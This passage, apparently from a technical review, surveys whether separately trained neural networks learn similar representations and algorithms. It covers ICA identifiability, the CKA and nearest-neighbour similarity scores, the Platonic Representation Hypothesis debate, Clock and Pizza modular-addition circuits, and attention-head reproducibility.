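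Finding the best rigid motion requires comparing the two copies directly, while ICA works on each copy separately. ICA achieved 25% of the possible improvement for the language models, 40% for the classifiers, and nearly 60% for masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in missing parts of a picture. The axes ICA finds are therefore partly reproducible, but they don't make the coordinates of two language models interchangeable.

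### Agreement and truth

Nelson and colleagues distinguish between statistical and structural identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if every training run gives the same one, up to a simple transformation and perhaps a small error. It is structurally identifiable if it matches the hidden factors that generated the data, such as the position and size of an object in a picture. Runs that all recover the true factors must agree with each other, but runs can also agree without recovering them, just as two kitchen scales that both add 100 grams give the same wrong weight for an apple.

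ICA illustrates the gap. As a way to make copies agree, it needs only a rule that picks the same axes each time. For those axes to be the true factors, the world has to cooperate. The theorem that Nelson and colleagues give for this case adds several assumptions:

- The true factors are independent of each other and don't follow a bell curve.
- The process that turns factors into data roughly preserves distances.
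- The network reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

Sliding a white square across a black picture satisfies the second assumption, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Enlarging the square fits the assumption less well, because each step changes more pixels when the square is already big. For photographs or text, nobody has a complete list of the factors, so nobody can check the assumptions directly.

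The method works moderately well on data whose factors are known. Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders on four image datasets and scored how far each coordinate tracked a single factor, from 0 to 1. ICA raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. But on the one dataset of real photographs, which showed a robot arm, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44, and a specialised method reached 0.51.

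They also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, where differences between laboratory batches can hide the effect of altering a gene. They tested how well a classifier recognised altered cells in batches it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, its AUROC was 0.663 with the original representation, 0.690 after whitening and 0.705 after ICA, while a random rotation in place of ICA gave 0.679. The ICA axes are evidently useful for this task, but the experiment can't show that they are the true axes because the underlying factors are unknown.

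The first assumption fails in the dog photographs. If most photographs of dogs have a watermark, floppy ears and watermarks aren't independent. Every retrained copy may then learn the same direction for "ears or watermark", even though that direction mixes two separate causes.

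## Do networks with different seeds and architectures represent data alike?

The identifiability theorems assume that two networks have equal outputs, but the outputs of retrained copies differ. Researchers measure how alike the copies' representations are by running the same inputs through two networks, recording one layer's activations in each and computing a similarity score. Several scores are common, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same two networks.

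### Four similarity scores

Suppose n pictures pass through both networks. The matrix X holds the first network's activations, with one row per picture and one column per unit, and Y holds the second network's. Researchers usually centre the columns first by subtracting each unit's average.

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the pictures. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums. The mean canonical correlation is the average of the correlations within these pairs.

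Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between pictures. For each network, it lists the dot products between the activations of all pairs of pictures. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing networks, and its linear version simplifies to

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

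where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Procrustes distance scales both representations to the same overall size, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap. For each picture, nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k closest pictures in each network and measures what share of them the networks have in common.

Suppose X has two columns, u and v, which are centred, have length 1 and are at right angles. Let Y = [10u, v], so the second network's first unit responds ten times as strongly and nothing else differs. Canonical correlation matches u with 10u and v with v. Both matches are perfect, so the score is 1. For CKA, YᵀX has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, XᵀX has 1 and 1, and YᵀY has 100 and 1. Therefore

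CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√2 × √10,001) ≈ 0.71.

CKA gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The direction u accounts for half the variance in X but 99% in Y, so the two lists of dot products differ.

Nearest-neighbour overlap depends on the pictures. If pictures A, B and C have the coordinates (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.3) in the first network, B is closer to A than C is. In the second network, B is at (1, 0) and the others are unchanged, so C is closer to A.

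| Score | Changes that don't affect it | Result for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Any reversible linear map | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | 0.67 (0 is a perfect match, 1.41 the maximum) |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Anything that keeps each picture's nearest neighbours | Depends on the pictures |

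Reordering the units counts as a rotation or reflection, so it changes none of these scores.

### Which differences should count?

Rescaling a unit can leave a network's function unchanged, which is a good reason for a similarity score to ignore such rescaling. But Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against a score that ignores every reversible linear map. First, if a layer has at least as many units as there are pictures, a linear map can usually turn any representation into any other, so even unrelated networks get a perfect score. Second, training is sensitive to scale, and retrained copies tend to share the directions in which their activations vary most, but such a score gives those directions no more weight than the others.

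One test of the similarity scores used ten copies of an image classifier trained with different seeds. For each layer of one copy, it checked whether the layer scored most similar in another copy was at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and mean canonical correlation found it 1.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On transformers, all the scores did better than chance.

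The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. This is plausible for retrained copies, but the scores are partly meant to measure whether it's true. Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about representations is incomplete without specifying which transformations leave a representation "the same". By that standard, "X and Y are alike up to a linear map" and "X and Y have different geometry" can both be true.

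### Early work on convergent learning

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues asked whether different networks learn the same representations, a question they called convergent learning. They paired individual neurons whose activations correlated across two networks. In 2018, Liwei Wang and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activations through linear combinations, and found only very small groups in the middle layers.

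Another 2015 experiment suggested more similarity. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another through a simple trained connection. The combined network still worked well, even when the two classifiers had been trained on different sets of photographs. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

Kornblith and colleagues found that the copies agreed mainly on the directions with the largest variance, which helps reconcile these results. In the last hidden layer, which had 64 units, the copies shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Two copies can therefore have a high CKA and work well when joined, even though most of their lower-variance directions don't match.

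### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

More recent work compares networks that have much less in common. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The shadows correspond to the pictures and text that networks are trained on.

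"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. An image's nearest neighbours overlapped more between models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks than between weaker models.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, meaning that 1.6 of ten neighbours matched on average. With 1,024 picture–caption pairs, about 0.1 would match by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

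They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also derive convergence in an idealised world, where a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. For the best such network, the dot product of the representations of a and b equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

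PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If dogs appear in 10% of scenes, leads in 5% and both in 2%, their pointwise mutual information is log(0.02 / (0.10 × 0.05)) ≈ 1.4. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and neither loses any information, then pictures occur together as often as their captions do, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same dot products between their representations.

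Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Longer and more detailed captions gave a higher overlap, in line with the derivation. The derivation also covers only one family of training objectives, and Huh and colleagues don't expect networks built for a single narrow task to converge.

Some critics accept that networks converge but reject the conclusion about reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a badly lit horse triggers the same activation as a dog, the activation could stand for "dog", in which case the network has made a mistake, or for "dog or badly lit horse", in which case it hasn't. Two networks could represent the same similarities between all pictures without settling which of these the activation stands for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that networks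 share structure, but objects that the world's events and their probabilities are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One reason is width. If we pair the pictures with captions at random, the average CKA is

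√(r₁ r₂) / (n − 1),

where r₁ and r₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two representations. For 1,024 pairs, this is about 0.10 if both representations have 100 effective dimensions, and 0.39 if both have 400. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k / (n − 1), whatever the width.

The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a high score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which means 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

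To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recomputed the highest score over all layers each time. They took roughly the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold τ and defined the calibrated score as

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, for example, while a perfect score stays at 1.

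They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as before. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ranking by ability.

| Score | Correlation with ability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

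They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They found the same pattern for video and text, although only the larger video models showed the trend in nearest neighbours.

The neighbour result is good evidence for the local part of the claim. The case against global convergence is weaker, since a correlation of 0.45 is not zero. The original hypothesis also never relied much on CKA. Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with it, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

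### Does the correction remove too much?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself can remove a real trend. The highest CKA and the threshold may come from different layers. After shuffling, the highest scores come from the layers with the most effective dimensions, which needn't be the layers that match best when the captions are correct. Here is a made-up example:

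| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA over all layers | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Threshold for the highest CKA | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated score | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The larger model has a higher raw score but a lower calibrated score. If the threshold for its best-matching layers alone were also 0.10, its calibrated score at those layers would be 0.29, and the upward trend would return.

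Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. They measured the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead of searching for the maximum, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of the four families. They concluded that global convergence is still an open question.

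This seems right, although their results are mixed. They had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would hold after calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

Preprocessing mattered even at a fixed depth. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before scaling every representation to the same length. After subtracting the chance level, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for nearest-neighbour overlap with clipping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. So the local trend, too, can reverse under a reasonable change in preprocessing.

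### Neighbours, distances and larger collections

Unlike nearest-neighbour overlap, CKA covers all pairs of pictures and depends on how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these two differences. They linked all the pictures into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects everything, and counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap also grew with model size, which they took as evidence of global convergence.

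However, the tree always links each picture to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The tree overlap therefore adds little to what nearest neighbours already show.

You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, and the trend weakened as they made this requirement stricter. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39, the overlap fell to between 35% and 39% of its original value. At a setting ten times as strict, about 6% remained. At that setting, a 10% difference reduces a link's weight to almost nothing, so even small differences between the models' distances are enough to fail the test.

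Measured similarity also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that nearest-neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other cars. With many more cars in the collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car in the same pose, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. The paper concluded that the models share only a coarse structure.

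Shi and colleagues reproduced the fall in overlap on a different set of photographs. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the median overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 to about 14 times chance. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed nearly constant. The models' broad neighbourhoods therefore match much more than their lists of closest items do. This fits the claim about coarse structure, and an overlap of 0.16 can't be interpreted without knowing the size of the collection.

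### Untrained networks can be more alike than trained ones

Shuffling the captions gives the score to expect from two unrelated representations, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights each. They ran 800 questions about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions through both the trained models and untrained versions with random weights.

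| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

They attribute the similarity of the untrained models to features transformers share, such as the residual stream and the rule that each word can draw only on earlier ones. Random layers also tend to keep similar inputs similar, so two untrained models may agree because they receive the same questions. Shuffling can't correct for this, because the relation between the two representations is real even though neither model has learned anything.

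A CKA of 0.6 between two trained language models is therefore not evidence that they have learned the same thing. But the result doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis, because training could first make models less alike, and further training or greater size could then make them more alike again. Testing this would require comparing models of different abilities with their untrained versions, which the averages above don't do.

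Usama and Chang also found that models' representations aren't consistently more similar on questions the models answer correctly. CKA was 0.897 on the questions that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right. In maths the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest this is because maths problems allow fewer ways to reach the right answer, but they haven't tested that explanation.

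### Seed, architecture, data and size

A change of seed seems to matter much less than a change from pictures to text. In the experiment with growing collections, Shi and colleagues included pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Based on the typical rates of decline, nearest-neighbour overlap fell by about 4% for these pairs between the smallest collection and the largest, compared with 58% for pairs of vision models and 91% for pairs of one vision model and one language model. But there were only four seed pairs, all of one model size, and the vision models differed in several ways at once.

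How much the seed matters can depend on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, for which the task determines the compressed representation only up to a reversible linear map. Without weight decay, the differences between the initial weights persisted, and none of the 48 pairs of runs had a CKA within 0.01 of a perfect match, however much data they used. With weight decay, pairs reliably came that close when trained on 4,096 or more examples. Real networks were more alike than the theory for linear autoencoders predicts. Even without weight decay, the nearest neighbours agreed to within the chosen tolerance in all 96 pairs of image classifiers trained on 250,000 pictures.

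A different training objective can change distances without changing their order. In a small theoretical model, Shi and colleagues trained pairs of learners with two different objectives on the same kind of data. With about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs agreed on the order of all distances between eight test inputs, but the distances themselves never matched. This doesn't explain why large pretrained models agree better on neighbours than on geometry. If their distances differed only in this way, an adjustment that preserves the order of distances should remove most of the mismatch, but it explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than simple rescaling and shifting did.

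The evidence on architecture is mixed. Kornblith and colleagues matched the layers of image classifiers with and without residual connections, and making a network deeper seemed to insert new layers between the old ones. But *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the representations of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, clustered by architecture. This was true whether similarity was measured with CKA or a variant of canonical correlation.

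The training data affects late layers more than early ones. Networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different late ones. These early layers were far more similar to each other than to those of untrained networks. This doesn't contradict the finding above that untrained language models resemble each other, because it compares trained networks with untrained ones. The amount of data about a particular item seems to matter too. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and found that the two kinds of model represented common words more similarly than rare ones. They suggest that a model's representation of a rare word is noisier because the model has seen fewer examples of it.

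Size is the hardest factor to isolate. Kornblith and colleagues found that wider copies were more alike, with CKA approaching 1. Some of that increase could be due to width raising the scores by chance, since they didn't compare the scores with shuffled data. Another explanation, from Bangachev and colleagues, is that a wider layer can keep different features closer to right angles, so the features interfere less and the models really do become more alike. In the families of language models behind the Platonic debate, width, depth and the number of weights grow together, so a trend across a family can't show which of them is responsible.

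## Do independently trained networks use the same parts and algorithms?

Two networks can place the same inputs close together and still compute their answers in different ways, so a similarity score can't show whether retraining reproduces an algorithm. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. The strong version is that networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. The weak version is that they share only general principles, which each network implements with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

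Testing either version requires knowing what algorithm each network uses. Researchers have come closest to this with small mathematical tasks, where they can list every possible input.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Most of the networks below add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible input pairs.

A trained network often arranges the numbers evenly around a circle. The number a has the coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the circle's frequency. Consecutive numbers are k places apart on the circle.

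Neel Nanda and colleagues found a small transformer that appeared to add the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply coordinates, because

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

and a transformer can use attention for the multiplication. In a similar network whose attention was fixed at a constant, Zhong and colleagues found a different method, the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two vectors, which gives the midpoint between the two numbers. Seen from the centre of the circle, the midpoint's direction is half the sum of the angles, sometimes plus half a turn. Doubling the direction gives the sum and cancels the half turn. ReLU units can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

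On a 12-hour clock, with angles measured from 12, the two methods work like this:

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Midpoint's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 0°, 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300°, 90° | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 120°, 270° | 30° | 195° | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30°, 210° | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60°, 240° | 300° | none | 0 |

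The last two rows show the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is always the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% accurate when they kept three.

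The two algorithms also give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but only the Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues tested for this dependence with a measure that is 0 if the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer.

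They then trained many networks with mixtures of constant and learned attention. Networks with mostly constant attention used the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly learned attention used the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between the two. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the Clock. The initial weights could also affect which algorithm a network used, and some networks seemed to combine both.

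Clock and Pizza are not the only algorithms these networks learn. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and for models with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Shuffling five cards

Chughtai and colleagues studied a wider family of tasks. One uses the 120 possible ways of reordering five cards. The network receives two reorderings and has to name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

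Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(a) to every reordering a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the reorderings. They call such an assignment a representation, which is a different use of the word from a layer's activations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks work as follows:

1. The embeddings convert the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
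3. The output layer scores each candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the inverse of ρ(c) and adding up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix.

In modular addition the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a different matrix representation, and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

There are several representations for five cards. The simplest, called sign, assigns 1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it can only halve the number of candidates. The standard representation uses a different 4 × 4 matrix for every reordering and is enough on its own to solve the task.

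Across 50 random seeds, the networks learned the sign and standard representations most often and three others less often. They never learned the largest one, which uses 6 × 6 matrices. Most runs used two representations, but some used more. Fewer runs learned a second 4 × 4 representation than the standard one, even though the second performs better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues also examined networks trained on six other groups (the mathematical name for such systems of operations) and found the same algorithm in all of them. They concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and contradicts strong universality.

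Even the shared algorithm is disputed. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same architecture on the same card task and described a different mechanism. One unit works roughly by adding two numbers, one for each reordering. The first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the first reordering moves the fifth card to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the second reordering brings the top card from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The numbers cancel only if the two positions match, which means that the fifth card ends up on top. A ReLU unit also outputs zero for negative sums, so other units with the signs reversed have to cover those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of card and position, identify the combined reordering.

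The two accounts attribute much the same information to the network, but they differ over whether its units multiply matrices or check positions. If we write the results of the 25 checks in a grid, with a 1 wherever a card moves to a position and a 0 elsewhere, we get a matrix for the reordering. The standard representation is this matrix with a constant part removed. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits later work by Wilson Wu and colleagues with reconciling the two accounts. Still, two teams that knew the task completely and had every weight described the mechanism differently, which is a bad sign for explaining larger models.

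Jeong and colleagues also showed that agreement between seeds can be misleading. They calculated before training that exactly two representations could solve the card task with the fewest dimensions. All 20 of their ordinary runs favoured the same one, even in runs where the other started with a larger share of the embedding. They don't know why. With random initial weights, about 13% of the embedding lies in the other representation's directions. Raising this share to 15% made three out of ten runs switch, and raising it to 18% made all five runs switch.

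### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us reconstruct a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number below 91 on both lists.

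Since 59 is prime, this method can't break addition modulo 59 into smaller problems. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use less exact information instead. A unit with a given frequency is active for a range of neighbouring numbers on that frequency's circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually scattered around another, so a few circles together can identify the answer.

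They also worked out how many circles are enough. Suppose the network uses m randomly chosen frequencies and adds up a cosine for each, so that the correct answer scores m. For addition modulo n, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, both in transformers of the Clock and Pizza types and in simpler networks. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learn all the available frequencies (29 for n = 59). McCracken and colleagues can't explain why.

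Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They looked at what the hidden units receive, before the ReLU. If a unit treats both inputs alike, it receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb),

where φ is a constant that differs between units. The two sums in brackets are the coordinates of the two vectors added together. The units therefore receive the Pizza's midpoint (times two) and nothing else about a and b.

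Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the input to units of one frequency, and the points formed a disc, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. A network that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, used four dimensions, and its points formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Adding the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc, so the researchers count both as one family.

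This is strong evidence that the two kinds of transformer share a first step. But Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the outputs, so the later steps presumably differ to some extent.

Whether modular addition supports universality therefore depends on what we compare:

| What we compare | Result |
|---|---|
| The frequencies a network uses | Vary between runs |
| How the output scores depend on the inputs | Differs between the published Clock and Pizza networks |
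| What the units of one frequency receive | A disc with either kind of attention, a torus with embeddings side by side |
| The abstract algorithm | The same for nearly all the networks studied |

All four results can be true together. The first is unsurprising because, for a prime such as 59, multiplying all the numbers by a constant can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency suits the task better than another.

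The more coarsely we describe networks, the easier it is to find agreement between them. "It adds modulo 59" is true of every network that solves the task, but it doesn't explain how any of them does so. An abstract description is informative only if a network could solve the task without fitting it. McCracken and colleagues' description meets this standard because it predicts a small number of frequencies, and the networks without trainable embeddings don't fit that prediction. But the description is too coarse for editing a particular network, which requires knowing which frequencies that network uses.

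### Attention heads in retrained language models

Nobody can write out the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers compare parts across separately trained copies. Bali and colleagues compared attention heads in 26 architectures. They trained 50 copies of each model with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each version of GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers.

They described each head by its attention pattern, a table of how strongly each word in a prompt draws on each earlier word. The tables have the same rows and columns in every copy, so researchers can compare them directly. To find out how reproducible a head is, Bali and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

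1. They calculated the cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and that of each head in the same layer of another copy, using the same prompt.
2. They averaged the similarities over 100 prompts.
3. They kept the score of the best-matching head.
4. They repeated this for all the other copies and averaged the results.

A score of 1 means every other copy has a head with the same pattern. In one eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but didn't change the overall trend.

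Unrelated heads don't score 0, so a score of 0.70 is a weaker match than it may sound. Suppose one head always attends to the current word and another always attends to the first word. Their similarity is 0.33 on a prompt of three words, because the first word can attend only to itself, and falls to 0.02 on a prompt of 50 words. This may partly explain why the measured stability fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Choosing the best match among several heads also raises the score, especially in early and late layers, where heads within a layer resemble each other and a good match is easier to find. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect how distinctive the heads there are.

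The effect of weight decay is easier to interpret because the comparison uses the same architectures and measure. Switching from the training method Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the rest of each update, made heads clearly more reproducible in models with 8 and 12 layers, but only slightly more reproducible in models of the usual design with 2 and 4 layers. The models predicted text about as well with either method, so two equally good training methods can differ in how reproducible the resulting circuits are.

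Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that add to it. This makes sense if different sets of heads can add up to similar totals. But they measured the residual stream with CKA, which ignores rotations and can be high even for untrained models, so the two stability scores aren't directly comparable.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) found more agreement in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They trained four copies of a small language model with two layers and 16 attention heads. For each of many words in context, they estimated how small changes to each head's weights affect the word's prediction, which gives 16 numbers per word. They drew a map that places words with similar numbers close together. Words of the same type, such as numerals or the ends of words, appeared in similar regions of the map in all four copies, and the maps developed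 in similar ways during training. The two studies don't conflict, because this comparison was mostly visual and the model was much shallower than those in which Bali and colleagues found the largest differences.

### What, where and how

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared how two larger models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, process 58 programming constructs in Python and 57 in Rust. For a construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that contained a real loop and another in which the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. Wilam counted neurons as specific to the construct if they were active for every prompt in the first set but not for the second set. The proportion of the construct's active neurons that are specific to it measures how much dedicated circuitry it has.

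- **What:** The models largely agreed on which constructs have the most dedicated circuitry. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.
- **Where:** The share of dedicated neurons peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Each model used a similar depth for both languages.
- **How:** For six simple Python keywords, including "import" and "break", the number of active neurons in Qwen rose sharply in layers 2 and 3. In DeepSeek it stayed near zero until layers 10 to 12 and then grew steadily.

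If this pattern holds more widely, a list of the concepts that matter in one model is a reasonable starting point for another, but engineers shouldn't expect an edit that works in layer 18 of Qwen to work in layer 18 of DeepSeek.

The agreement on "what" is only moderate, and some of it may come from using the same prompts for both models. One exception is a group of nine Rust terms related to types and traits. These terms shared an unusually large number of neurons in Qwen, but Wilam didn't detect the group in DeepSeek.

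The result for "where" depends on what counts as an active neuron. Wilam used the same cut-off for every layer of both models, although the typical size of activations can differ between them. Simple classifiers could also tell real constructs from stray keywords with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information isn't confined to layers 17 to 19. Experiments do support some special role for those layers. Disabling the neurons dedicated to a Python construct clearly impaired Qwen's predictions in the expected way for four constructs, with the largest effects in layers 18 to 21. The effect was marginal for two others, and not measurable for constructs with fewer than about 20 dedicated neurons. For "break", disabling random neurons had a larger effect than disabling the dedicated ones. Wilam did not run this test on DeepSeek or Rust.

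With only two models, Wilam can't tell why they differ. Qwen and DeepSeek have different architectures, training data and initial weights, and any of these could have moved the peak by a dozen layers. Retraining either model with a new seed would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

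## How much do explanations change after retraining?

Retraining a network can change which frequencies it uses to add numbers, or which attention heads it uses to predict words. Anyone who relies on an explanation of the network will want to know whether retraining would change the explanation too.

An explanation can change even if the network stays the same, because some interpretation tools are themselves trained with some randomness. Sparse autoencoders are the main example. When their results differ between training runs on the same network, the difference must come from the tool, so it makes sense to measure this variation separately from the changes caused by retraining the network.

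### Retrained classifiers

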